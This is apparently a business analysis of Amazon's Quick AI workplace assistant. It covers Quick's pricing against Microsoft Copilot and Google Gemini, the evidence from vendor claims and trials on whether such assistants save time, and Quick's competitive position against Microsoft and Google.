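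Quick doesn't require a Microsoft subscription, but it needs mail, a calendar and documents to work with, and most companies already pay Microsoft or Google for those. The fairest comparison is therefore between the prices of Copilot and Quick as add-ons. For 500 people who already have E3, Copilot adds $15,000 a month and Quick Professional adds $10,250.

For small firms, this advantage mostly disappears. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* listed Copilot Business in November at $21 a user per month, reduced to $18 for the first year for customers who bought by the end of December. For a firm of 20 that already has the required Microsoft 365 Business plan, Copilot would cost $360 a month in the first year with the discount and $420 after that. Quick Plus would cost $400 and Professional $650. A firm without a Microsoft 365 plan could buy Business Standard with Copilot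 for $23.50 a user, which is $3.50 more than Quick Plus and includes Word, Excel, email and Teams.

Microsoft also charges separately for longer agent work. Everyday chat and help in Word or Outlook come with the license, within limits that Microsoft says most users never reach. Cowork, Code and Autopilot, the features for longer jobs, use Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. Asböck (2026) points out in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* that users need both the license and the credits.

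According to Millward, a light task uses up to 300 credits, or $3. A medium one, such as preparing a briefing document, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting, uses up to 700, or $7. Twelve medium tasks a month could add as much as $84 to Ruth's $30 license. If each took 15 minutes of agent time, the 12 would use three of her eight included hours. That time is a guess, so she should time a few during the trial. Someone who chats all day but rarely hands off a long job might do better with Copilot, because Quick also meters chat.

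Microsoft does more than Amazon to prevent surprise bills. Quick's Enterprise plan charges for extra hours by default. Microsoft began turning on usage billing by default for new Copilot Business licenses in November, but it doesn't charge for usage until an administrator sets a spending policy.

Google's Gemini Enterprise cost around $30 per user a month when it launched in October 2025, according to Parameter's *Amazon unveils Quick Suite AI for business users via AWS*. That price is too old to use in a 2027 budget, so a company should get a current quote from Google and ask whether it depends on already paying for Google Workspace.

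## Does an assistant like this save time?

Assistants like this probably save time, mostly on email. In a large randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, people with a license spent about an hour and a quarter less on email each week, but no less time in meetings. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of Quick. The only figures come from Amazon and its customers, and they are weaker evidence than they seem.

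### Amazon's three figures

In its April launch article, Amazon wrote that Quick saves 3M's sales representatives more than five hours a week. It also wrote that leaders at Amazon Books spent 80% less time on coordination documents and that engineers cut factory test times by 67%. Amazon didn't explain how it measured any of these savings. It published all three figures on the day the desktop preview opened, so they are very unlikely to reflect everyday use of the desktop app.

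The second and third figures almost certainly come from AWS's *Accelerate Project Delivery with AI-Native Execution System on Amazon Quick*, which has the same percentages and explains them. Eric Hass wrote it about a system he designed for the part of Amazon Books that prints books to order.

The 80% time saving that Amazon's launch article attributes to "leaders" comes from one product leader's work on one document, which set out how a project's hardware, software and operations had to fit together. Such a document used to take about 10 hours of work over two weeks. She started from a draft by Quick and finished in under two hours. Hass puts the reduction for the team's documents in general at 50–75%, which is below the figure Amazon advertised.

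The 67% reduction is in the time it takes to write a plan for testing new factory equipment, which fell from 15 hours to less than five. Running the tests took 10% less time, because Quick found some that overlapped. A manufacturer reading Amazon's article would expect a 100-hour test to take 33 hours, but according to Hass's account, it would take 90.

Neither figure has a comparison group, such as colleagues who wrote similar documents that month without Quick. The "before" times seem to be estimates of what the work typically took. Hass also does not count the hours the team spent connecting SharePoint, Slack, email and its project software, and choosing good examples for Quick to follow. The percentages don't show how much time the team saved in a year. Ten hours saved per test plan is 120 hours a year if the team writes one a month, but 10 if it writes one a year.

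The 3M figure is the hardest to check. Nithin Ramachandran, 3M's vice president of data and AI, described the company's use of Quick at an Amazon conference in December 2025. According to a machine-made transcript that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, he said that salespeople had been spending more time collecting information than analyzing it. 3M used Quick's browser plug-in to bring customer and product data to whatever page salespeople had open, and to help managers prepare for coaching meetings. Ramachandran did not mention saving five hours, or any other amount of time. On its customer page, AWS quotes another 3M executive on the sales team's efficiency, also without a number.

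Five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week. A salesperson who used to spend a whole day each week assembling customer files might well save that much. But Amazon doesn't say whether 3M timed its staff or asked them for estimates, or whether the figure covers all of them or only the most enthusiastic users. Without those details, the figure isn't reliable enough for Ruth's employer to base a budget on.

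### What the chosen customers report

For the September release, AWS published statements from Southwest Airlines, LabCorp and the PGA Tour. AWS chose these customers, and it is unlikely to have published a statement from a company that tried Quick and gave up.

None of the three statements includes a figure for hours saved. Southwest's Justin Bundick says Quick "cuts time-to-insight significantly". AWS put his statement under its description of the Activity Feed, but he was talking about asking questions of company data and building agents. LabCorp was still evaluating Quick, and its chief AI officer praised how fast people could build prototypes. The PGA Tour's Randall Kato said prototypes took days instead of weeks. The statements are decent evidence that people at large companies like building things with Quick, but not that the feed saves anyone time on email.

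Genpact, a business services company, told AWS that a tool it built with Quick saves nearly 100,000 hours a year in collecting payments. AWS's page doesn't give the number of people involved, so the saving could be 50 hours each for 2,000 people or 500 hours each for 200.

BMW was more cautious, and its vice president Céline Laurent-Winter said at the December conference that the company still needed to learn more about Quick's costs and benefits. At the same session, Amazon vice president Pasquale DeMayo said that 42% of companies' AI projects fail, and that people complete 70% more work when the combination of human and AI succeeds. The 70% figure is a poor forecast for buyers because they can't know in advance whether their own project will succeed.

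The closest thing to an outside assessment is an analyst note from SoftwareReviews, *Amazon Quick Suite Unveils AI-Powered Productivity Tools for All Employees*. It recommends that companies try Quick on one narrow task first and weigh the gains against the costs of training and integration.

### A randomized trial of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which does some of the same work as Quick, such as summarizing mail and meetings, drafting replies and finding company documents, has much better evidence behind it. Microsoft ran a six-month experiment with 66 firms and 7,137 office workers during Copilot's early rollout. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* explains that each firm nominated at least 100 people and set aside at least 50 licenses for a random selection of them. Because the selection was random, the people who got a license should have been no keener on AI than those who didn't. Microsoft's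 software also logged how they spent their time, so the experiment didn't rely on their memories or guesses.

| Activity | Hours a week before the trial | Change for everyone with a license | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in Outlook | 11.7 | 1.3 fewer | 3.6 fewer |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | 0.3 fewer | 0.8 fewer |
| Stretches of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | 1.4 more | 4.0 more |
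| Meetings in Teams | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

The researchers calculated the last column by attributing the entire average saving to people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, which is right only if the license did nothing for everyone else. A later analysis counted everyone who used the tool at all, 80% of license holders, and found that they saved two hours a week in the second half of the trial. Employers pay for idle licenses too, so 1.3 hours is the most useful figure for a budget. That is still well above the five minutes a day that Ruth's Professional seat has to save.

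People with a license replied to about as many email threads as before, and about as quickly, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time rather than neglected some of it. They also finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 42 hours sooner, in calendar time rather than hours of work, down from an average of 12 days. The time taken to finish documents that people wrote alone did not clearly change.

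Microsoft sells Copilot, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it published the disappointing result for meetings. Its marketing was more selective. *AI Data Drop* highlights a consulting firm where people with Copilot spent 16% less time in meetings, although there was no change across all the firms combined. With 66 firms, about three would show a statistically significant increase or decrease by chance alone.

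### Three British government evaluations

The British government has tested Copilot on a large scale, mostly by asking people about it. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave licenses to 20,000 employees in 12 organizations. Two participating departments also published their own evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covered six months, and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered three. The evaluations overlap, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

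| Evaluation | People with licenses | Comparison group | Time saved | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes a day | Users' own estimates |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 2,535 staff without Copilot | 19 minutes a day | Surveys of both groups |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | None for the diaries, five people for the test tasks | Small savings on most tasks | 300 diaries and a few timed tasks |

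The Department for Work and Pensions estimated larger savings for finding information (26 minutes) and writing email (25 minutes), so the 19 minutes is apparently an average across the eight tasks it asked about, not their sum. The department did not ask about meetings or documents before the trial, so it had no earlier figures to compare with later answers about them.

The Department for Business and Trade reached the least favorable conclusion. It found no evidence that the time people saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But 72% of the people who kept diaries were satisfied with Copilot.

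### Why the results differ

The 1.3 hours a week that Microsoft logged as saved on email is about 15 minutes a working day, not far below the 19 and 26 minutes that British civil servants reported saving across a wider range of work. The results differ more on particular tasks and on whether the saved time led to anything.

Self-reports are least reliable when people have to estimate how long a job would have taken without AI. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade made such estimates in diaries, which suggested that Copilot saved time on data analysis. The department then observed six people doing set tasks with Copilot and five doing them without it, and an analyst marked the work without knowing who had used it. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the Copilot users took longer over the Excel analysis and made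 more mistakes. They produced slides over seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Eleven people are too few to settle how good Copilot was at Excel, but the test shows why a company should time some of the work itself.

People who choose to take part may also differ from their colleagues. At the Department for Work and Pensions, licenses went to volunteers and to people their colleagues had nominated. The department adjusted its results for interest in AI, but acknowledged that this may not remove all the bias. About half of the license holders answered the survey, compared with just over a quarter of the other staff it invited.

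License holders at the Department for Business and Trade averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to add up to 26 minutes a day. That is possible for a long meeting summary but unlikely for an email. The people who reported large savings probably used Copilot much more than the average license holder.

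Studies also differ in what they subtract from the time saved. The Department for Business and Trade asked people whether they had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. If either answer was no, it counted the time as lost. If Ruth spends ten minutes getting a chart from an assistant and then throws it away, the department would subtract those ten minutes, while a survey covering only successful tasks would leave them out.

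This helps explain why some tasks took longer with Copilot. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, scheduling took about 35 minutes longer and making images about 30 minutes longer. The diaries contained only 14 cases of scheduling and 22 of image generation, so these averages could easily change in a larger study. Nearly a third of users also reported spending more time checking presentations and code.

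Finally, saving individuals time may not help an organization get more done. In Microsoft's trial, people finished their email sooner but didn't complete more documents as lead author. Ruth can change how she handles email on her own, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. The researchers looked for larger effects among people who had more close colleagues with Copilot and found no clear difference. But even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had a license on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when everyone has one. The British result isn't proof that Copilot had no effect on output, because productivity was not the main focus of the department's evaluation, as Computing notes.

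### What changes when the assistant acts unasked

In all these trials, Copilot mostly responded to requests. Quick can do that too, and its email drafts could plausibly save about as much time as Copilot's. But its feed and background agents work whether or not Ruth asks.

This could increase the savings, because a scheduled briefing doesn't depend on Ruth remembering to request it. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 30% of license holders used Copilot on an average working day. The feed could also spare her from reading unimportant messages, while a drafting tool helps only after she has decided to answer one. AI models have also improved a lot since these trials, the last of which ended in March 2025, so an assistant's poor work on a spreadsheet in 2024 is weak evidence of how one would perform in late 2026.

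But Ruth would lose some control over where the assistant can waste her time. She can stop asking Copilot for slides after two bad decks, but she can't choose which emails the feed will get wrong. Earlier research on missed alerts suggests that she may also notice less herself once she has an aid. The steady number of replies in Microsoft's trial doesn't rule this out, because those workers could still see their ordinary inboxes.

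Agents that act without being asked can also create work. If Ruth's routine prepares a briefing every weekday morning and she needs only two a week, she has to skim or dismiss the other three. Each request for approval also interrupts her. Ten approvals might take only five minutes, but if they arrive throughout the day, they could break up the longer stretches of concentration that Copilot's users gained.

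### A trial that would test the feed

A large employer could test whether the feed saves time by randomly assigning staff to three groups: one without Quick, one with Quick's chat but not the feed, and one with both. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the feed's effect, provided the administrator can withhold the feed separately. If colleagues share agents and briefings, the company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because otherwise someone with Quick might pass its work to a colleague who is supposed to be working without it.

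The company would need to log time in Outlook, Slack, the CRM and Quick, on phones as well as laptops. If Ruth answers Dana from the feed, her Outlook time falls even if the reply takes just as long, so a log of Outlook alone would wrongly suggest that the feed had saved time. The company should also count time spent on setup and checking, including rewriting the feed's instructions.

Such a trial needs a lot of people because the time spent on email varies so much from person to person. In Microsoft's trial, the standard deviation between workers was 6.8 hours a week, so a simple comparison would need about 730 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one hour. If the company also logged everyone's time for some weeks beforehand, it could compare each person with their own earlier habits. If those habits explained 64% of the variation, about 260 people per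 group would be enough. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would raise the number again.

To count missed items, reviewers would read a sample of the original messages from all three groups without knowing which group each person was in. They would mark the messages that needed action and set a deadline for each, then check whether anyone had acted in time. If people without the feed miss 5% of the messages that need action and people with it miss 8%, the reviewers would need about 1,100 such messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone gets 10 of them a day, as Ruth does, that is one day's mail from 110 people in each group. The company would have to tell staff beforehand that reviewers might read their mail.

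Other salespeople could then grade the replies and briefings, once someone has removed the names and any sign of which tools the writer used. The graders should check prices and promises against the contract.

A six-month trial would be sensible. The feed is likely to improve as it learns, and staff may gradually stop checking their inboxes, so the company should compare the first month with the last. It should also count everyone assigned to the feed, including people who gave up on it, because otherwise the trial would measure only how well the feed works for those who like it.

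Before the trial starts, the company should decide how many missed messages it would accept for a given saving in time.

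## How strong a challenge is it to Microsoft and Google?

Quick is a serious rival to Microsoft's and Google's assistants at companies that use software from several vendors. It is a much weaker threat to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, the suites of mail, documents and calendars that such assistants draw on. Amazon wasn't trying to replace those suites with Quick until November 2026, when it announced documents, spreadsheets and slides of its own. At the time, it was still withdrawing from that market.

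### Amazon's argument

Many companies buy their office software from several suppliers. Ruth's mail is in Outlook, her colleagues talk in Slack, and her deals are in Salesforce. Amazon argues that Microsoft's assistant works best with Microsoft's programs and Google's with Google's, while Quick works equally well with either. When Quick launched, Amazon told Tech Brew (2025) that it wanted to bring all of a company's context and data into one place.

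Suppose Ruth asks, "What discount did we promise Dana?" A colleague suggested 12% in Slack, Ruth's manager approved 10% in an Outlook email, and somebody entered 12% in Salesforce. An assistant that reads only Salesforce would wrongly answer 12%, while one that reads only Outlook would correctly answer 10% but leave the error in Salesforce. An assistant that reads all three could point out the conflict, so Ruth could fix it before the invoice goes out.

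This is a good reason to want an assistant that works across different vendors' products, but it favors Quick only if Copilot and Gemini can't do the same.

### What Microsoft and Google offer

Both companies' assistants now connect to a range of other companies' software. Microsoft 365 Copilot has connectors for services such as Salesforce, ServiceNow and Google Drive. Google has two overlapping products: Gemini features inside Gmail and Docs, and Gemini Enterprise, an assistant for searching company data and running agents. Gemini Enterprise could already connect to Microsoft 365 and Salesforce when it launched in October 2025.

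| | Quick | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google's Gemini products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connectors | More than 50 at launch, and over 1,000 more apps through MCP | Salesforce, ServiceNow, Google Drive and others | Microsoft 365, Salesforce, SAP and others, through Gemini Enterprise |
| Background agents | Scheduled and continuous agents in Amazon's cloud | Cowork, introduced in March 2026 for long jobs | Workspace Studio, introduced in December 2025, for jobs that start on a schedule or after an event |
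| Prioritized inbox | One feed for mail, chat, calendar and CRM | Copilot marks important mail in Outlook | AI Inbox in Gmail, which Google began testing in January 2026 |
| Phone apps | iPhone and Android, including the feed | iPhone and Android | iPhone and Android |

Microsoft and Google add features often, so the table shows the least a buyer should expect from them.

The number of connectors is a poor basis for choosing among the three products. Ruth needs about five, and how well each one works matters more. If a Salesforce connector could read a deal but not update it, she would have to enter every meeting by hand. Background agents and phone apps don't set Quick apart either, since all three companies offer both.

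The clearest difference is the Activity Feed. The inbox features that Microsoft and Google introduced sort their own mail, while Quick ranks a Slack message from Ruth's manager against an email from Dana and a change in the CRM. Ranking items from different apps is more useful if it works, but it is harder than ranking email alone, and Google has more experience with email, having offered Priority Inbox in Gmail since 2010. Microsoft or Google could probably add chat and CRM items to an inbox without inventing anything new, so Amazon can't count on keeping this advantage for long.

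Ruth's employer could test Amazon's argument in an afternoon by writing down ten real questions whose answers are spread across Outlook, Slack and Salesforce, then putting them to each assistant with the same accounts connected. If Copilot and Quick each get nine right, the company has little reason to choose Quick for its reach across apps.

### Who owns the mail

When Quick launched, GeekWire wrote that Amazon's main weakness was having no productivity suite of its own, unlike its rivals, so it had to persuade people to add Quick on top of the tools they already used.

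Quick therefore depends on its competitors. When Ruth asks about an email, Quick has to get it from Microsoft's servers, on terms Microsoft sets. Companies that use Microsoft or Google accounts to sign in to their software may also depend on those accounts to let employees into Quick. The labels that can keep a confidential price list out of Quick come from Microsoft Purview. If Microsoft reduced how much mail outside programs could read, Quick would get worse without any effect on Copilot.

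Such a restriction is a realistic possibility. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed Slack's terms to stop other companies' software from copying and indexing messages in bulk. Reuters reported that the change affected Glean, a competitor of Quick. Quick still connects to Slack, but a supplier can weaken an assistant that relies on its data by changing its terms in this way. Microsoft has reasons to be more careful. Many of its large customers also use AWS and would complain, regulators might object, and Copilot needs access to other companies' data too.

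Microsoft's Copilot is also easier to sell than Quick. A company that already uses Microsoft 365 can add Copilot to an existing contract, and Copilot can work with the mail and files already there. To adopt Quick, the company has to review another supplier, set up connectors and decide what each may do. AWS has a large customer base of its own, the largest in cloud infrastructure according to The Next Web's *Amazon tried selling office software and failed*. But the engineers who choose a company's servers often don't choose its office software.

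### How many people use each one

Microsoft has by far the largest base to sell to, with 450 million enterprise users of Microsoft 365, according to The Next Web. The consulting firm Accenture has rolled Copilot out to all 743,000 of its employees, and 89% use it in a given month. That is an impressive share, although it includes anyone who opens Copilot even once that month.

But most Microsoft 365 users did not have the paid assistant. Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, or about one for every 30 of those 450 million users. Google said in February that it had sold more than eight million seats of Gemini Enterprise. Both figures have probably grown since.

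Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many paying users Quick has. The closest figure is from October 2025, when Amazon said tens of thousands of its own employees had Quick, but those employees didn't choose it over Copilot with their own budget. Any total from Amazon would probably also include customers who came from QuickSight.

Microsoft had sold one Copilot seat for every 30 users. Providing a company's email therefore didn't guarantee selling it an assistant, and most of Microsoft's customers were still available to a competitor such as Amazon. But many of those companies may have looked at Copilot and decided they didn't need any paid assistant. Amazon would then face the same doubts with a less familiar product.

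### WorkDocs, Chime and WorkMail

Amazon has tried to sell office software before. By February 2017 it had competitors to several of Microsoft's main office products (Fortune, 2017). WorkMail, announced two years earlier, provided email and calendars. WorkDocs stored and shared files, like OneDrive and Google Drive. Chime, then a week old, was for online meetings.

| Product | What it did | What became of it |
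|---|---|---|
| WorkDocs | File storage and sharing | Closed in April 2025 |
| Chime | Online meetings | Closed in February 2026 |
| WorkMail | Email and calendars | Support ends in March 2027 |

According to The Next Web, all three failed to gain traction. Amazon gave WorkDocs an advantage many new products lack by including it in Prime Business, a membership for companies that shop on Amazon. It stopped offering this benefit to new members on 6 May 2024, according to Amazon Business' *Removal of Amazon WorkDocs as a Prime Business Benefit* (2024). AWS had already stopped taking new WorkDocs customers on 26 April, according to *Amazon WorkDocs Woes*, a blog post by the training company Tech Reformers. Customers had a year to move their files before AWS turned off the WorkDocs website and the programs that connected to it on 25 April 2025.

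Forbes summed up the worry about Quick in the headline "Amazon Quick Walks Into The Trap That Killed WorkDocs". Even if a company accepted that WorkDocs worked, it could still see no reason to leave OneDrive, where it already kept its files and its employees already knew how to share them.

Quick, as Amazon sold it until November, mostly avoids this problem. Ruth can use the Activity Feed without moving any files, and it helps her even if no one else at her company has Quick. If she stops using it after a month, her mail is still in Outlook. WorkDocs required a much bigger commitment, because a shared folder is useful only if colleagues put their files in it too.

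### Amazon's answer

Amazon's executives present the company's lack of office software as an advantage. "We don't have a big legacy of SaaS or, frankly, a franchise to protect," Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, said in April 2026. (SaaS is software that companies rent over the internet.) She argued that this lets Amazon design products around agents from the start, and that doing so will be harder for others.

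White's argument has some merit, because Microsoft earns a great deal from people who open Word and Excel and so has little reason to build an agent that makes those programs unnecessary. But she was speaking at an event where AWS also launched specialized applications for supply chains and hiring, and her argument fits those better. The Next Web similarly attributes Amazon's earlier failures to competing with Microsoft through general tools for office workers, and sees more promise in specialized tools based on Amazon's experience of running warehouses and hiring at scale. Quick is a general tool for office workers, so by this reasoning it is riskier than the specialized applications.

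Amazon's wider strategy, according to The Next Web, is to build agents that replace applications instead of working inside them, so that it doesn't need millions of people to have those applications already. Quick hasn't replaced them yet. Most of its work for Ruth still ends in Outlook, Slack or Salesforce, and someone has to keep paying for all three.

On 30 November Thakkar made the related argument that most productivity tools are decades old and that "bolted-on" AI never reaches its full potential. This is a fair complaint about some Copilot features, but it applies just as well to Quick's own add-ins for Word and Excel.

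### The browser version and the Microsoft add-ins

Those add-ins are older than some of the November news suggests. AWS's *Amazon Quick Microsoft 365 extensions are now generally available* (2026) is dated 17 August and covers Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. In Word, Quick can redline a contract (mark proposed changes for the other side to see). It can also clean up data and build charts in Excel, make slides from a company's templates, and manage an Outlook inbox.

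Intranet from the Trenches, a newsletter about workplace software, considered this strategically important because AWS had put its agent inside the programs that many people already use all day. Ruth can ask for the latest agreed price while she is writing the proposal, which saves her some copying and pasting. She may also end up with two assistants in the same Word window, Copilot and Quick, with different memories and different access to her company's data.

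In November, AWS updated the add-ins and browser extension and released a new web version of Quick. According to AiSeek's *AWS Quick adds a browser workspace, updated extension and Microsoft 365 add-ins* (2026), the web version has the prioritized feed, the daily briefing and the same agents, skills and connectors as the desktop app. Conversations, agents and files sync across browser, desktop and phone; in September, AWS had promised this only for desktop and phone. An agent that Ruth starts in the browser keeps running after she closes it. Dashboards and Spaces did not change.

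This matters for competition because workers whose employers don't let them install new programs can now try most of Quick without installing anything, much as they can use Gmail or the web version of Outlook.

The new name came with Quick's first advertising campaign, which Adweek covered, according to AiSeek. The campaign presents Quick as software for work rather than private life. This distinguishes it somewhat from ChatGPT, which many employees first used at home. White had already drawn this contrast at the October 2025 launch, when she said of ChatGPT, "you can't use it at work", according to The American Bazaar (2025). That was an exaggeration, because OpenAI already sold a version for companies.

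### Documents, spreadsheets and slides

On 30 November Amazon announced Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides, which overlap directly with Word, Excel and PowerPoint and with Google's equivalents. Swami Sivasubramanian called them a "new kind of productivity suite" at a press briefing (Kelly, 2026, *AWS Quick*).

People and agents edit the same file. An agent can answer comments and make tracked edits, and it has its own cursor so colleagues can see where it is working. Files can also stay connected to live data. In Amazon's example, when a sales team closes a deal and updates the CRM, Quick suggests the matching change in finance's spreadsheet, with a link to the source.

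This could save Ruth's company a weekly round of copying figures, but it could also spread mistakes faster. A wrong renewal figure in the CRM would appear in the forecast as a suggestion with a link to its source, and the finance team would find the same wrong figure when they followed the link. Someone would have to check the contract to catch the error.

Quick Sheets supports more than 500 common spreadsheet functions, so most people's ordinary formulas should work. It also supports pivot tables, which summarize large tables by category. Its engine holds data in memory by column, which makes it quick to add up one field across many rows. A company that relies on old workbooks full of macros (small programs stored in a spreadsheet) should test those before planning a move.

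Much of the coverage made the new programs sound closer to ready than they were. By early December, Amazon's recent announcements stood as follows:

| Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 add-ins | Generally available since August, updated in November |
| Web version with the feed | Available since November |
| Catalog of agents and connectors for seven industries | Preview |
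| Quick Docs | Preview, with the rollout just starting |
| Quick Sheets and Quick Slides | Preview planned for January 2027 |
| Quick on HP computers | Planned for 2027 |

CBS News' *Amazon introduces docs, sheets and slides tools* gave the preview dates on the day of the announcement. Amazon had started to roll out Quick Docs by 4 December, according to Millward's (2026) *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools*.

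These programs have the same problem WorkDocs had, which is that a document has to work for everyone who edits it. The feed was useful even if only Ruth used it. But suppose she writes Dana's proposal in Quick Docs. Her company's lawyer and Dana's both review contracts in Word, so either the lawyers start using Amazon's program or Ruth sends them a Word copy, and someone then has to keep the two versions consistent.

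The investment bank William Blair reached a similar view in a report on 2 December. It said that replacing Microsoft's and Google's programs with products like Quick Docs could take time because the incumbents are entrenched, though it also saw the release as a sign of AWS's ambition. This probably understates the obstacles, since time alone won't move a company's contracts out of Word. Amazon would need to offer something that Word users want badly enough to persuade their colleagues to switch, and its best candidate so far is live data with visible agents.

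Amazon's record makes that persuasion harder, because it closed WorkDocs even though it could have afforded to keep it. AWS earned $45.6 billion in operating income in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). While Quick Docs is in preview, Amazon doesn't promise its users even the year's notice that WorkDocs customers got. A sensible company would start with documents it could easily export or do without, such as meeting notes.

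Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said in his December keynote that Amazon added the programs because customers increasingly want to stay inside Quick instead of switching between applications. If so, Amazon's interests are starting to look more like Microsoft's, because Amazon used to have no document program of its own to favor. Once it has one, Quick may gradually work better with Quick Docs than with Word, and Amazon will have a reason to let that happen.

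### An assistant in every window

Russell Jukes, chief digital information officer at the IT services company DXC, told Millward that an employee writing an email might use Copilot, while one already working in Quick would use Quick. "No one has quite nailed the AI interface situation," he said, and he expected more vendors to try. He thought Amazon had an advantage because it owns the layers underneath, while others have only an overlay.

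DXC is an AWS partner and has built an adviser for its own staff in Quick, so the favorable part of his comment deserves some caution. His description of how people behave is more useful. It suggests that many will use whichever assistant is already in front of them, which helps the company whose software they already work in, such as Microsoft for people who spend the day in Outlook.

Companies may not have to choose only one assistant. In a Morgan Stanley survey that Millward also reports, 60% of companies had added a coding model while keeping the ones they already had. If office assistants follow the same pattern, Quick could sell well alongside Copilot without displacing it. Employers would then pay for both, and employees like Ruth would have to keep track of which assistant they had given information to, such as the details of Dana's discount.

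The HP partnership is an attempt to reach users earlier. The two companies plan to offer Quick to business customers in 2027 on selected HP AI PCs, which are built to run some AI models themselves. Quick would use hybrid inference, in which a model on the computer handles some tasks and a model in the cloud handles the rest. HP's Gagan Singh said this would help organizations "control their information and reduce their token spend" (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches AWS Quick, an AI-powered workspace*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process and that vendors often charge for.

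Summarizing a contract on the laptop could be cheaper and more private than sending it to Amazon. Privacy also depends on where Quick stores the summary, and by November it kept conversations in the cloud. Even with Quick on HP's computers, Amazon would still depend on a rival, Microsoft, for the operating system on Windows machines.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI also want to provide the AI assistant that employees use at work, and Amazon has a stake in both. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. It also invested $50 billion in OpenAI in early 2026, according to Fortune. In April, AWS announced it was bringing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its coding agent, Codex, to Bedrock, according to daily.dev's *Top announcements of the What's Next with AWS, 2026* (2026).

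Anthropic is also moving into office software. It has test versions of Claude Whiteboards, which Millward compares to Word, and of a spreadsheet program called Claude Sheets. Claude Data, which resembles Microsoft's dashboard software, is already generally available. Amazon's planned spreadsheet will compete with both Excel and Claude Sheets, even though Amazon partly owns Anthropic.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns the mail systems that companies use, so both depend on Microsoft and Google, as Amazon does. But they have a strong following among people who already use Claude or ChatGPT and may ask their employers for it by name. Amazon can profit even if those employers agree, through its investments and the models it sells on Bedrock, while Microsoft has less to gain if its customers stop using Word.
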